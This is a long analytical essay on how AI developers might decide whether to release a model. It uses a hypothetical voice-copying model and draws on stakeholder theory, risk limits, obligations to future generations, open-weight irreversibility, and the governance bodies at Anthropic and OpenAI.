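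Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit in advance would make it harder for a developer to look at an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. The limit would also let the developer compare different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths. Without that comparison, the developer might set a stricter threshold for help with cyberattacks than for a more dangerous ability.

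The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well. Koessler and colleagues (2024) accept that there are few past incidents to learn from and that experts struggle to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes and unforeseen dangers. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers. A company also has a reason to estimate low, since a high estimate could delay its release.

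In the hoax example, if the true individual risk could be a hundred times lower or higher than the estimated 1 in 10 million, the expected number of deaths could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2,000 a year. At the top of that range, each person's risk would also exceed HSE's broadly acceptable level.

Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that developers should rely mainly on capability thresholds. This is sensible because a developer can test a model's abilities much more reliably than it can predict what strangers will do with them. But uncertainty remains, because someone still has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to justify restrictions, and that decision relies on an estimate of risk even if nobody writes it down.

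Frequent harms are also easier to estimate than rare ones. A developer could offer the voice-copying model to a limited number of hosted users, count hoax calls for several months and revise its estimate before expanding access. It could not estimate the chance of a faked order starting a war this way. The objection is therefore much stronger against limits on rare catastrophes than against limits on frequent, smaller harms. The objection also gives developers a reason to start with hosted access, where they can observe misuse.

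### Does a limit replace stakeholder analysis?

A risk limit replaces part of stakeholder analysis, because a developer can apply it without consulting the people at risk, ranking them by influence or knowing who they are. This is a major advantage for future victims of hoax calls, who have no way to put pressure on a company.

Setting the limit still involves stakeholders. HSE describes its boundaries as the result of negotiation that reflects "the value preferences of stakeholders". Parliament discussed the reports on Canvey Island before the figure became a general criterion. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits for AI, and suggest that the public could also be consulted.

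A map also helps in deciding what the limit covers. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, so someone has to identify those places first. Koessler and colleagues discuss one definition that would cover only direct harm, which includes harm from malicious users but excludes job losses caused by AI. Under that definition, voice actors would remain on the stakeholder map, but the limit would not protect their livelihoods.

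A stakeholder map cannot supply a numerical limit on risk, so a developer has to set that limit separately. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of rules for accidents that could kill 1,000 people. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set that level at 1 in a billion. The rules cover different activities, so they are not directly comparable, but a developer that adopted the Swiss figure would be 100,000 times stricter than one that adopted the British figure. With the same map and the same estimate of risk, it might have to withhold a model that it could release under the British figure.

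A limit on deaths also leaves out the benefits of a release, unless whoever sets the limit accounts for them. Maritime regulators have tried to account for benefits by using company revenue to estimate an activity's value to society. Under this method, synthetic voices that a charity gave to patients for free would be valued at zero, because the charity would earn no revenue.

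## Can people who do not yet exist be stakeholders?

People born after a release will have interests that the release can harm, so a developer can include them on its stakeholder map. But most of firms' reasons for listening to stakeholders don't apply to them, because they cannot bargain, pay, complain or answer a survey. A release may also change who is born, and it is hard to say that it harmed people who would not otherwise have existed. A developer can still help future people by avoiding steps it cannot reverse and by appointing someone to represent them.

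### The case for including them

In *Future Generations and Business Ethics*, Jeurissen and Keijzers (2004) argue that companies share in a general responsibility to future generations. They say that moral rights, utilitarianism and theories of justice each support that responsibility, so a reader need not accept all three. Their examples are finite energy sources and biodiversity, where one generation can use up what later ones will need. They conclude that future generations belong among a firm's stakeholders, and propose a "third arena", alongside government and the market, for debating how to protect them.

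In *Extended stakeholder theory*, Zsolnai (2006) reaches the same conclusion differently, by redefining a stakeholder as anyone who matters morally and whom the business affects, whether or not they have any influence over it. He relies on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that responsibility need not be mutual. A parent owes care to a newborn who can give nothing back, and Zsolnai thinks a business owes something similar to future people whose lives it affects.

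The older definitions are harder to extend to future people. Freeman and Reed's wide and narrow senses both refer to "identifiable" groups or individuals, and nobody can identify a person who will be born in 2085. Phillips bases a firm's obligations on the benefits it accepts from people, but future people have not contributed anything. They also rank low on Mitchell and colleagues' measure of salience because they have no way to gain power over the firm, whereas a fraud victim can at least find a lawyer.

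None of this refutes Zsolnai's argument, since a duty can exist even if its beneficiary cannot enforce it. However, his definition does not specify how much future people's interests should count. A developer that discounted future harms by 3% a year would treat a death a century from now as about one-nineteenth as important as a death today. If it gave present and future harms equal weight, the interests of everyone yet to be born could outweigh those of everyone alive.

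### The non-identity problem

Suppose the developer of the voice-copying model publishes its weights, and impersonation becomes so common that by 2090 people cannot trust a call from their own family. Mira, born in 2085, objects to the release. But the release also changed small things in many people's lives, such as when they came home and when they conceived a child. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child. These changes spread over six decades, so without the release Mira would almost certainly never have existed. If her life is worth living, it is hard to say that the release made her worse off.

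Derek Parfit made this puzzle, the non-identity problem, famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The problem also seems to affect how people behave. Grodeck's *Cooperating With Future Generations* describes an experiment in which participants were less generous when their choice affected who would exist, though this does not show that they were right to be.

Parfit's own reply was to compare outcomes rather than what happens to each person. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which people have worse lives is worse, even if they are different people. This explains what is wrong with the release, but it gives Mira no personal complaint. It also doesn't cover choices that change how many people are born. Adding up everyone's well-being would cover them, but then a vast population with lives barely worth living could count as better than a smaller, flourishing one,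 which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman argue that an act can harm someone by putting them in a bad state, such as pain or illness, even if they would not otherwise have existed. On this view, Mira could complain if a model had helped someone create the disease she suffers from. Critics object that parents would then harm every child they conceive, because every child will sometimes be ill.

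Caspar Hare suggests caring about people under a description, such as "accident victims". An official who tightens car safety rules changes which people have accidents, so she may not make any particular victim better off. She still does her job well if accident victims, whoever they are, have milder injuries. This reply suits a stakeholder map best because the map's rows already describe roles. A developer can ask how the pensioners of 2090 will fare without asking who they will be. But Hare's reply leaves a difficulty for contractualists, who count only the complaints of particular individuals.

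David Boonin accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that such choices wrong nobody. His view is consistent, but it would let a developer leave distant generations in almost any conditions, as long as their lives were still worth living.

The problem does not affect children who are alive or conceived when the developer releases the model, since the release cannot change who they are. It is most awkward for extinction. If a faked military order started a war that killed everyone, no future people would exist to complain, so a map that counted only personal complaints would show no loss to them.

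### Starting with the next generation

According to Esade's *Why firms are unable to think about future generations*, Arenas has serious doubts about whether future generations can be stakeholders. To avoid these difficulties, Arenas and Rodrigo (2013) suggest in *The Challenge of Future Generations for Business Ethics* that firms start with overlapping generations, whose lives partly overlap with those of people alive today. They distinguish a thick morality, which applies between people with close ties, from a thin one, which applies to all human beings. They also appeal to indirect reciprocity, the idea that people who cannot fully return what they received from their parents' generation can pass something on to their children.

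This makes the row for children on the voice-copying map much more practical, since some of them will be able to speak for themselves within a few years. The company's employees and customers also have children, which gives them a reason to care that they may not have for people in the 23rd century.

The proposal leaves out anyone who will be born after today's people have died. They can still be protected indirectly if each generation protects the next, but not from harms that skip several generations, such as nuclear waste that leaks after 300 years. Most of the plausible effects of a voice-copying model, such as fraud, lost work and distrust of recordings, would appear within a few decades, so the omission matters less here than it would for nuclear waste. It matters most for extinction. Living people already have a strong reason to prevent that, but the map would omit everyone who would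 otherwise have lived later.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Future people matter most when a developer chooses between hosted access and open weights. The developer can withdraw hosted access later, but Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) emphasises that publishing weights is irreversible. Publishing them in 2026 therefore removes the option of withdrawing the model, which people might want in 2036.

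Withholding weights can also do harm that nobody can undo, which weakens the apparent case for caution. Stanford HAI lists scientific research, adaptation to local needs and use on private hardware among the benefits of open models. Without the weights, a patient may die before getting a synthetic voice, and later people might inherit less medical knowledge because researchers started work later. A clinic that builds a service on an open model also benefits because the developer cannot take access away.

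A hypothetical example shows what irreversibility adds. Suppose open weights would produce 10 more units of benefit a year than hosted access if they are safe, and 50 units of harm a year if they are dangerous. They have a 10% chance of being dangerous, the effects last 20 years, and a year of hosted use would show whether they are.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50) | 80 |
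| Host for a year, then publish only if safe | 19 × 0.9 × 10 | 171 |
| Host permanently | Baseline | 0 |

Withholding the weights permanently is the worst option here, because it gives up benefits that outweigh the expected harm. Waiting a year is the best, because it loses one year's benefit if the weights are safe, as is likely, and avoids twenty years of harm if they are not. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

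The result depends on the developer learning something. If a year of hosted use revealed nothing and the developer then published anyway, the expected result would be 19 × 4 = 76, slightly worse than publishing at once. The result also depends on the probability of danger. If it were 1%, publishing now would yield 188 and waiting 188.1, which are almost the same. Irreversibility therefore supports a delay with a purpose and an end date, but gives much less support to keeping weights closed indefinitely.

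In practice, a developer may never know that a model is safe. Stanford HAI recommends measuring marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond that of existing technology and closed models. The researchers judged this risk low for automated discovery of software flaws in 2024, but considerable for faked sexual images, which are closer to the voice-copying model. They also warned that a marginal risk that is low today could rise later, which matters more for open weights than for hosted access.

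However, a model can remain available long after it stops being important. By 2090, a voice model from 2026 will probably be a curiosity, and it will affect people then only if it changed something lasting, such as whether courts trust recordings. Another developer may also publish a similar model first, in which case waiting protects nobody. For most models, then, irreversibility mainly matters to people alive today and their children. It matters to later generations if a release could cause a catastrophe or permanently change an institution.

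The calculation also adds up benefits and harms regardless of whose they are. This avoids the non-identity problem, but someone who, like Scanlon, rejects adding up different people's gains and losses cannot use the calculation to settle the question.

### Giving future people a representative

A proxy is a person, body or procedure that represents people who cannot speak for themselves in a decision. Some evidence suggests that future people need one. *Study suggests present generation's negotiators ignore consequences for future generations* (Reinke, 2023) reports that German researchers found negotiators pursued their own interests at future generations' expense.

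In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested a remedy in a laboratory in Japan. Participants played in groups of three, one group after another, with each group standing for a generation. A group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen to divide among its members. If it took the larger sum, both amounts on offer to the next group fell by 900 yen. If it took the smaller sum, the next group faced the same choice. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to speak for future generations.

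The share choosing the option that protected later groups was 28% without a representative and 60% with one. This is a large effect for a small change, since the representative had no veto and could only try to persuade two other people. Tatsuyoshi Saijo, one of the researchers, writes in an account for the Intergenerational Foundation that he proposed the idea at a dinner, where another guest told him that the Iroquois had long considered the seventh generation in their decisions.

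The experiment is weaker evidence about companies. Participants knew exactly how much their choice would cost the next group, whereas a developer can only guess what a release will do to people in 2060. The sums were small, and some representatives may have done what the researchers seemed to want. The "future generations" were other participants who already existed, so the non-identity problem did not arise.

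In *Representatives of future generations as promoters of sustainability in corporate decision processes*, Bogacki and Letmathe (2021) apply the idea of representing future generations to firms. They say managers often think in the short term and neglect investments that would benefit later generations. A company could easily add a representative of future generations to a release meeting, but it would be harder to decide what that person could do if everyone else wanted to go ahead.

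### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body whose purpose extends beyond investors' interests. Neither company created its body specifically for future people, but both bodies have more formal power than the representatives in the Japanese experiment.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that people who have no contract with a firm cannot charge it for the harm it does them. The company expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and long-range risks, and to stay out of day-to-day decisions.

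The Trust's main power is over the board. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the Trust held a single special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The 2023 terms entitle the Trust to notice of certain major corporate actions, but Anthropic has not disclosed any right for the trustees to veto a release.

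Even the Trust's majority of four directors may not be secure. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors outright. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, will sit on this committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of that vote.

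If those three directors and the fourth Trust nominee all voted to release a model, they would outvote the Trust's other three directors, and replacing those three would not give the Trust another vote. The Trust can stop a release if the fourth nominee sides with the other three, or if it persuades one of the shareholders' directors. Either director could agree because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit when deciding whether to deploy a system.

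The trustees' independence has also come under strain. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive, and that in October the Trust had four members and a vacancy. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a clause in the original terms lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a safeguard in case an experimental structure went wrong.

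There is no public record of the Trust stopping or delaying a release. Its known actions are mostly board appointments. Anthropic said one of these, the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, gave Trust-appointed directors a majority. Narasimhan is chief executive of the drug company Novartis and now sits on the board's safety and risk committee. The trustees may have influenced releases privately, and directors may be more careful because the Trust can replace them, but outsiders cannot check either.

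Anthropic faces considerable commercial pressure. The Tech Portal puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to be confident that systems were safe before deploying them. Management made that commitment, and the trustees gained no new way to enforce it.

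### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's non-profit parent has more direct power over releases. Under the restructuring completed in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit. OpenAI accepted these terms in agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

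On questions of safety and security, the agreements also require directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests and consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This rule could protect future people from a catastrophe. It less clearly covers slower harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in recorded speech.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential. The Foundation was also not very separate from the company at that time, since all its directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

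Both bodies have to consider humanity as a whole, which includes patients who want a voice now and children who will grow up with the consequences. When those interests conflict, the trustees or committee members have to choose between them. The representatives in Kamijo and colleagues' experiment had a simpler job because they spoke only for the groups that came later. A developer that wanted similar representation for the voice-copying model could appoint someone to argue only for people born after the release, let that person delay the release of open weights for a fixed period, and publish the person's objections.

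## Can a stakeholder map produce a release policy?

A stakeholder map does not produce a release policy on its own. Developers who agree on every entry in the voice-copying map can still choose open weights, hosted access or a small trial with partners, depending on the rule they use to combine the entries. A map is much more useful for designing these options and for setting access conditions, complaint procedures and reasons for withdrawal.

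### One map, three policies

Suppose the developer focuses on four groups from its map: users, people who have lost their speech, people defrauded with copied voices, and voice actors. It could publish the weights. It could host the model and require proof of the speaker's consent before anyone copies a voice. Or it could give access only to ten vetted partners, such as speech clinics and audiobook publishers. The table shows each group's yearly gain or loss, in invented units, compared with not releasing the model at all.

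| Option | Users | People without speech | People defrauded | Voice actors | Total | Worst loss | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | +60 | +12 | −40 | −15 | 17 | −40 | 134 |
| Hosted, with proof of consent | +40 | +10 | −12 | −10 | 28 | −12 | 108 |
| Ten vetted partners | +5 | +8 | −1 | −1 | 11 | −1 | 28 |

A developer that adds up the gains and losses chooses hosted access, which has the highest total. One that wants to minimize the worst loss to any group chooses the partners, because no group then loses more than one unit.

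A third developer weights each group by how many of the salience attributes (power, legitimacy and urgency) it has, using illustrative counts. Users get a weight of 3, people without speech and voice actors each get 2, and people defrauded get 1 because they have only legitimacy before the release. Open weights then score 3 × 60 + 2 × 12 − 1 × 40 − 2 × 15 = 134, the highest weighted total, so this developer publishes the model weights.

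The three developers agree on all twelve entries, so their different choices must come from the ranking rule each one uses. The ranking rule also shapes the rest of the policy, because most of the other choices depend on the form of release.

A small change in one group's weight can also reverse the result under a single rule. Once the thefts begin, the victims' claims become urgent, which raises their weight from 1 to 2. Open weights then score 94 and hosted access scores 96. A developer that ranked groups by salience would therefore publish the model weights and find out only after the first thefts, when it could no longer recall the files, that hosted access now scored higher under the same rule.

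The result of minimising the worst loss depends on the baseline from which the developer measures losses. If the baseline is withholding the model, and withholding is also an option, the developer would never release the model, because withholding causes no losses. The developer could instead measure each group's loss from the best result that group could have had. Users would then lose 55 units under the partner scheme, which gives them 5 units, because open weights would have given them 60. The largest loss for any group is 39 units with open weights, 20 with hosted access and 55 with partners, so the developer would choose hosted access.

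Group totals also don't show how much each person gains or loses. If six million users share the gain of 60 and 4,000 victims share the loss of 40, each victim loses a thousand times as much as each user gains. Someone who compares individual complaints, as Scanlon does, would need these per-person figures as well.

Finally, the developer might dispute an entry. If it estimated the fraud losses from open weights at 25 instead of 40, the total for open weights would rise to 32 and exceed the total for hosted access. A company that wanted to publish the weights regardless could therefore get the result it wanted just by choosing a lower estimate.

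### Jensen's single objective

The economist Michael Jensen objected that stakeholder theory gives managers several objectives and no rule for trading one off against another. Without such a rule, he argued, nobody can hold managers to account. The developer's chief executive could defend open weights by citing the interests of users, or the partner scheme by citing those of fraud victims, and nobody could show that either decision was a failure.

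In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, Jensen proposed that managers use much of the structure of stakeholder theory but settle trade-offs by choosing the option that most increases the firm's long-run value.

To apply this rule, the developer needs to know what it would earn from each option, which the table does not show. A start-up that depends on subscriptions would probably host the model, because it cannot easily charge for files that anyone can copy. A company that sells computing services might publish the weights to attract programmers to its other products. Jensen's rule gives each company a clear answer, but the answers differ even though the effects on the public are the same.

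Under Jensen's rule, a company also considers fraud victims only to the extent that they cost it money, for example through lawsuits or new regulation. His argument that value maximization benefits society assumes that firms do not impose costs on outsiders, and he leaves such costs to governments. Fraud is one of these costs, and a victim can rarely trace a scam call to a particular model. Where the law does not yet address this problem, a developer that followed Jensen would have little reason to prevent fraud.

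Defenders of stakeholder theory deny that it lacks rules. Many stakeholder theorists have provided algorithms for trade-offs, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. This answers the charge that nobody can put the theory into practice, but a developer still has to choose among the algorithms. Rogge argues in a Harvard working paper that value maximization doesn't avoid trade-offs either. Managers who follow Jensen make one when they decide that a loss to a stranger matters only if it affects the firm's value.

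### Owners and everyone else

A developer can list everyone it affects and still have no moral basis for its decision. In *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis*, Goodpaster (1991) distinguishes stakeholder analysis, which identifies the affected parties and the effects on them, from stakeholder synthesis, which combines this information into a decision. He accepts that imagining the people affected can lead a manager to care about them, but says this is not guaranteed. A gang planning a voice scam might carefully map pensioners, their savings and their relatives without caring about them.

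Goodpaster criticizes two common kinds of synthesis. In a strategic synthesis, managers consider other groups only as means or obstacles to the owners' goals, which gives "business without ethics". In a multi-fiduciary synthesis, managers owe every group the loyalty they owe the owners, which gives "ethics without business".

A fiduciary has a duty to act in another person's interests, as a trustee does. If the developer of the voice-copying model were a fiduciary for all four groups, it would owe users the widest access and potential fraud victims the narrowest, so it would fail one of them whatever it did. It would also fail its investors if it gave up most of its revenue to protect the public.

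Goodpaster's solution is to keep the special duty to owners but limit it by ordinary morality. Owners cannot authorise managers to do what would be wrong for the owners to do themselves. An investor may not help a gang to rob pensioners, so the developer may not knowingly sell the gang access on the investor's behalf. The principle is much less helpful when the developer sells to the public and knows only that some buyers will be thieves.

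Critics dispute the basis of the special duty. They argue that legislators gave owners a privileged position because they considered it good public policy, and that legislators could change it. Company law already allows some variation, as in public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. A developer therefore has to state the priority it gives its owners as a premise.

Freeman rejects Goodpaster's starting point, the idea that business decisions and moral decisions are separate, which he calls the "separation thesis". His objection is convincing for the voice-copying model, since publishing the weights is both a commercial and a moral decision. But it doesn't settle how much profit the developer should give up to prevent a given amount of fraud.

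Freeman, Parmar and colleagues accept that stakeholder theory needs a moral foundation from elsewhere. In a 2010 survey, they describe it as a "genre" that can have different normative cores, meaning accounts of what a firm is for and to whom its managers have obligations. They list ten, including Kantian, libertarian and feminist versions and Phillips's principle of fairness. A libertarian developer might hold only the fraudster responsible for a theft, while a developer that followed an ethic of care might give special attention to the people most easily deceived.

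### Who counts, and in what units

In *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory*, Orts and Strudler (2002) regard stakeholder theory as a helpful reminder that a business involves more people than its shareholders. But they think it runs into "intractable philosophical difficulty" when applied to anything beyond the people who work in a firm or deal with it. Their main example is the natural environment, which they say has a value that no list of human interests can capture.

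Their argument also applies to a pensioner who has never dealt with the developer. A narrow definition of a stakeholder excludes her, and a wide one includes nearly everyone. Orts and Strudler argue that Mitchell and colleagues' three attributes do not help and, if anything, illustrate the problem with broad definitions. Bryson's *What to do when stakeholders matter* suggests that managers of public and non-profit organisations begin with an inclusive definition, because the definition affects who and what counts. This is reasonable advice for a developer too, but it assumes that people without power deserve consideration.

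Orts and Strudler also doubt that every value can be turned into money. The same doubt applies to the table, which treats a patient's new voice, a stolen pension and an actor's lost work as amounts of one thing. They discuss the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's argument that it is wrong to make some choices by price, and give the example of someone who chooses a spouse for the expected financial advantages. A more accurate estimate would not improve that decision.

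However, a developer that refuses to put numbers on harms and benefits still has to choose. If it moves from ten partners to hosted access, it accepts more fraud in return for wider access. Refusing does let it treat some claims as limits that no amount of benefit can outweigh.

Legal duties can work in this way. Orts and Strudler cite the American Law Institute's view that a company should not use a cost-benefit calculation to decide whether to obey the law, because a legal rule normally represents a community's decision that the conduct it forbids is wrong. If a law required developers to make sure that speakers had consented before anyone copied their voices, a developer could not enforce this after publishing the weights, so open weights would no longer be an option. This would reduce the disagreement without settling it. The developer that adds up gains and losses and the one that weights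 them by salience would both choose hosted access, but the one that minimises the worst loss would still choose partners.

### Redesigning the options

Critics say that stakeholder theory has no rule for trade-offs, and Freeman's main reply is that managers should change the options. Freeman, Parmar and colleagues say that when interests conflict, an executive should rethink the problem so that the company can meet the needs of a broad group of stakeholders. If a trade-off remains, the executive has to make it and then keep improving it for all sides.

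The consent check illustrates this. Suppose the developer first considered hosting the model without the check, with results of +45, +10, −30 and −14 for the four groups, a total of 11. Adding the check would lower the users' result by 5, because some would give up and others could no longer make harmless imitations. But it would raise the result for potential fraud victims by 18 and for voice actors by 4, bringing the total to 28. The conflict would be smaller but would remain, because users would do better without the check.

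The developer could then improve the check. If speakers had to prove their consent by reading a sentence aloud, someone who had already lost their speech could not do it. Letting a clinic vouch for the patient instead might raise the benefit to people without speech from 10 units to 12 without making the other groups worse off. A developer that gives every interest some weight should prefer this version, whichever of the three ranking rules it follows. In this case the map is enough to choose between the two versions, and a developer that had left patients off it might never have noticed the fault.

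According to Pies and Valentinov (2023) in *Trade-offs in stakeholder theory*, Freeman and his co-authors have since gone further and called trade-offs "more apparent than real". Pies and Valentinov complain that the literature gives no clear advice to managers who cannot avoid a trade-off. They would treat a conflict as an opportunity to change the rules under which people deal with each other, so that everyone gains, instead of some winning and others losing.

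A compensation fund would be one such change. Under hosted access, the developer could charge users an extra 22 units and pay them to fraud victims and voice actors. Users would keep 18, people without speech would keep 10, and the two compensated groups would lose nothing on balance. With open weights, the fund would need 55 of the users' 60 units, and the developer would have no practical way to collect them. This is another argument for hosting. But the fund would have to find the victims, and compensation might not restore a pensioner's confidence in answering the phone.

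Some choices are also hard to redesign. In two studies, Reynolds et al. (2006) found that managers had more trouble balancing stakeholders' interests when they could not divide a resource or when some stakeholders were more salient than others. Whether they could divide the resource also influenced whether they tried to balance interests within one decision or across several.

A developer can set different limits on hosted access for clinics, publishers and the public, but weights are either public or not. A developer that published them could try to make up for it later, perhaps by designing its next model to suit voice actors. That might be fair to the actors, but it wouldn't help someone who lost their savings because of the first model.

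Some defenders of stakeholder theory add that no theory removes the need for judgement. According to Pies and Valentinov, Freeman and his co-authors see the theory as a matter of knowing how to deal with stakeholders rather than knowing facts that hold for every firm. Judgement is unavoidable even for Jensen's manager, who has to guess what a scandal would do to the company's value in ten years. But outsiders can't check judgement exercised in private. If a developer writes down its ranking rule before it estimates the effects, it still needs judgement to apply the rule, but other people can see where they disagree with it.

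### Duties without balancing

In *Business Ethics Without Stakeholders* (2006), the philosopher Joseph Heath tries to derive a firm's duties without weighing every group's interests. He calls this a market failures approach. Society lets firms pursue profit because competition between them usually leads to an efficient use of resources. It doesn't when firms push costs onto outsiders, take advantage of customers' ignorance or abuse market power. Heath therefore argues that managers should not make money in these ways, even when the law allows it.

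Fraud committed with the voice-copying model harms outsiders, so the developer has a duty to reduce it. This duty doesn't depend on whether the victims have power, have contributed to the company or have asked for anything. The developer also has to be honest with users about how well it protects their recordings, and it should not lobby against rules that would make it pay for the harm its model causes.

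The other two groups have weaker claims. Voice actors who lose work to cheaper narration are harmed by ordinary competition, which Heath does not count as a market failure, though they could object if the developer copied their voices without paying. People without speech have no claim to be served, since a firm need not offer every useful product. Meeting their needs would fall to governments and charities. If the developer considers only users and fraud victims, the totals are 20 for open weights, 28 for hosted access and 4 for partners, so it would choose hosted access without needing figures for patients or actors.

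Heath's approach is clearly better for the pensioner, and it greatly reduces the number of interests that a developer has to compare. But it needs a standard for how much harm to outsiders is too much. A duty to eliminate all fraud would be too strict, because it would rule out even the telephone. If the developer instead aims for the most efficient level of harm, it has to compare users' gains with victims' losses, as in the totals of 20, 28 and 4. The developer also still has to find out who would be harmed, and a stakeholder map is a good way to do that.

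### Terms that a map can supply

Once a developer has chosen the form of release, the map helps it write many of the detailed terms. For hosted access, the developer could go through the four groups in turn.

| Group | Condition or service | What the developer would monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Notice before it changes or closes the service | Complaints about wrongly blocked requests |
| People without speech | Clinics may vouch for them, and they keep their voices if the service closes | Applications it has refused |
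| People defrauded | A complaint channel that does not require an account | Thefts confirmed by banks |
| Voice actors | Payment for licensed copies, and a register of voices that nobody may copy | Copies made without permission |

The complaint channel has to support several kinds of response to harm. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four: recourse, which stops the harm; repair, which corrects it; reparation, which compensates for it; and prevention, which acts before it happens. Suppose someone uses the model to fake a recording of a teacher insulting a pupil. The developer can stop the harm by blocking the user's account, help correct it by confirming to the school that the recording is fake, and compensate the teacher for lost pay. The consent check might have prevented the harm. If the model's weights were open, the developer could not block the user, but it could still compensate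 the teacher and, if it had a reliable way to detect fakes, confirm that the recording was fake.

The table also identifies what might lead the developer to withdraw access, such as a rise in confirmed thefts, but not how many thefts are too many. A developer that adds up gains and losses would cut access back to the ten partners if yearly fraud losses under hosted access rose from 12 units to more than 29, because the total for hosted access would then fall below the 11 for partner-only access. A developer that minimises the worst loss would not have extended access beyond the partners.

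Members of the public can also suggest such terms. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, asked 40 Americans to read short stories about harms from generative AI in the news media, such as manipulation and unemployment. After each story, they proposed four pairs, each naming an actor who could help prevent the harm and an action that actor should take. The researchers merged similar ideas and removed those that no policy could carry out, which left 228 pairs involving 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action. A second group of 86 people rated how far they agreed with the pairs and what priority each should have.

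The two groups did not always favour the same ideas. The first group named governments most often, in 27% of pairs, but governments appeared in only 10% of the pairs that the second group ranked in the top five for each harm. Only one pair required technology companies to obtain users' consent for training personalised AI. The second group gave it an average agreement rating of 6.24 out of 7 and ranked it among the highest priorities for harms involving loss of control. A developer that kept only the most common suggestions from a consultation would have discarded it.

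Bans and strict limits received the lowest ratings, which Barnett and colleagues attribute partly to American attitudes to regulation. People also disagreed sharply about some statements, which the averages don't show. The statement that employers should not replace human jobs with AI averaged 5.08, but its standard deviation of 2.23 was far above the usual 1.5, so some people strongly supported it and others strongly opposed it.

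The study is a useful source of ideas but weak evidence about what the public would choose. The participants were not a representative sample, and each pair averaged only about 16 ratings. Average agreement across all the pairs was 5.65 out of 7, which is less impressive than it sounds because nobody had to give up access to a tool in return for protection from it. Barnett and colleagues describe the method as brainstorming and warn that some proposals, such as government penalties for sharing false information, could be dangerous.

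They also needed a rule for ranking harms before participants saw any stories. To choose ten kinds of harm, they weighted severity at 0.4 and plausibility, magnitude and the effect on vulnerable groups at 0.2 each. One of the researchers, an expert on regulation, then replaced three of the ten with harms that policy seemed more likely to reduce. Different weights could have led participants to discuss different harms and propose different actions.

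### The premises a developer must add

To get from a map to a release policy, a developer has to add at least eight premises, and it should state them before it fills in the figures:

- a definition of a stakeholder, and the smallest stake that earns a place on the map;
- a baseline for gains and losses, such as the present situation or the best result each group could have had;
- a rule about evidence, which decides who has to prove a disputed harm and which estimate to use in the meantime;
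- a list of legal and moral duties that no total can override, such as a duty to obtain a speaker's consent;
- a ranking rule for the conflicts that remain after it has redesigned the options;
- a way of treating risk and time, including whether to judge a risk before or after the event, how much to discount harm to future people, and what it would give up to keep the power to withdraw a model;
- a commercial aim, and the amount of profit it would sacrifice to protect people who are not its customers;
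- thresholds for action, including the capability threshold at which it restricts a release and the level of observed harm at which it withdraws access.

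## What have developers' release decisions rested on?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide whether to restrict a model mainly by measuring what it can do. None of their safety policies requires them to consult the people a model would affect before releasing it. The number of people at risk has had more influence on who gets early access to a restricted model, most clearly when Anthropic chose partners for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In three other cases from 2025 and 2026, developers changed their practices only after a group they could have identified in advance suffered harm or protested.

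### What triggers a restriction

Capability thresholds are now standard in the industry. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most set such thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development.

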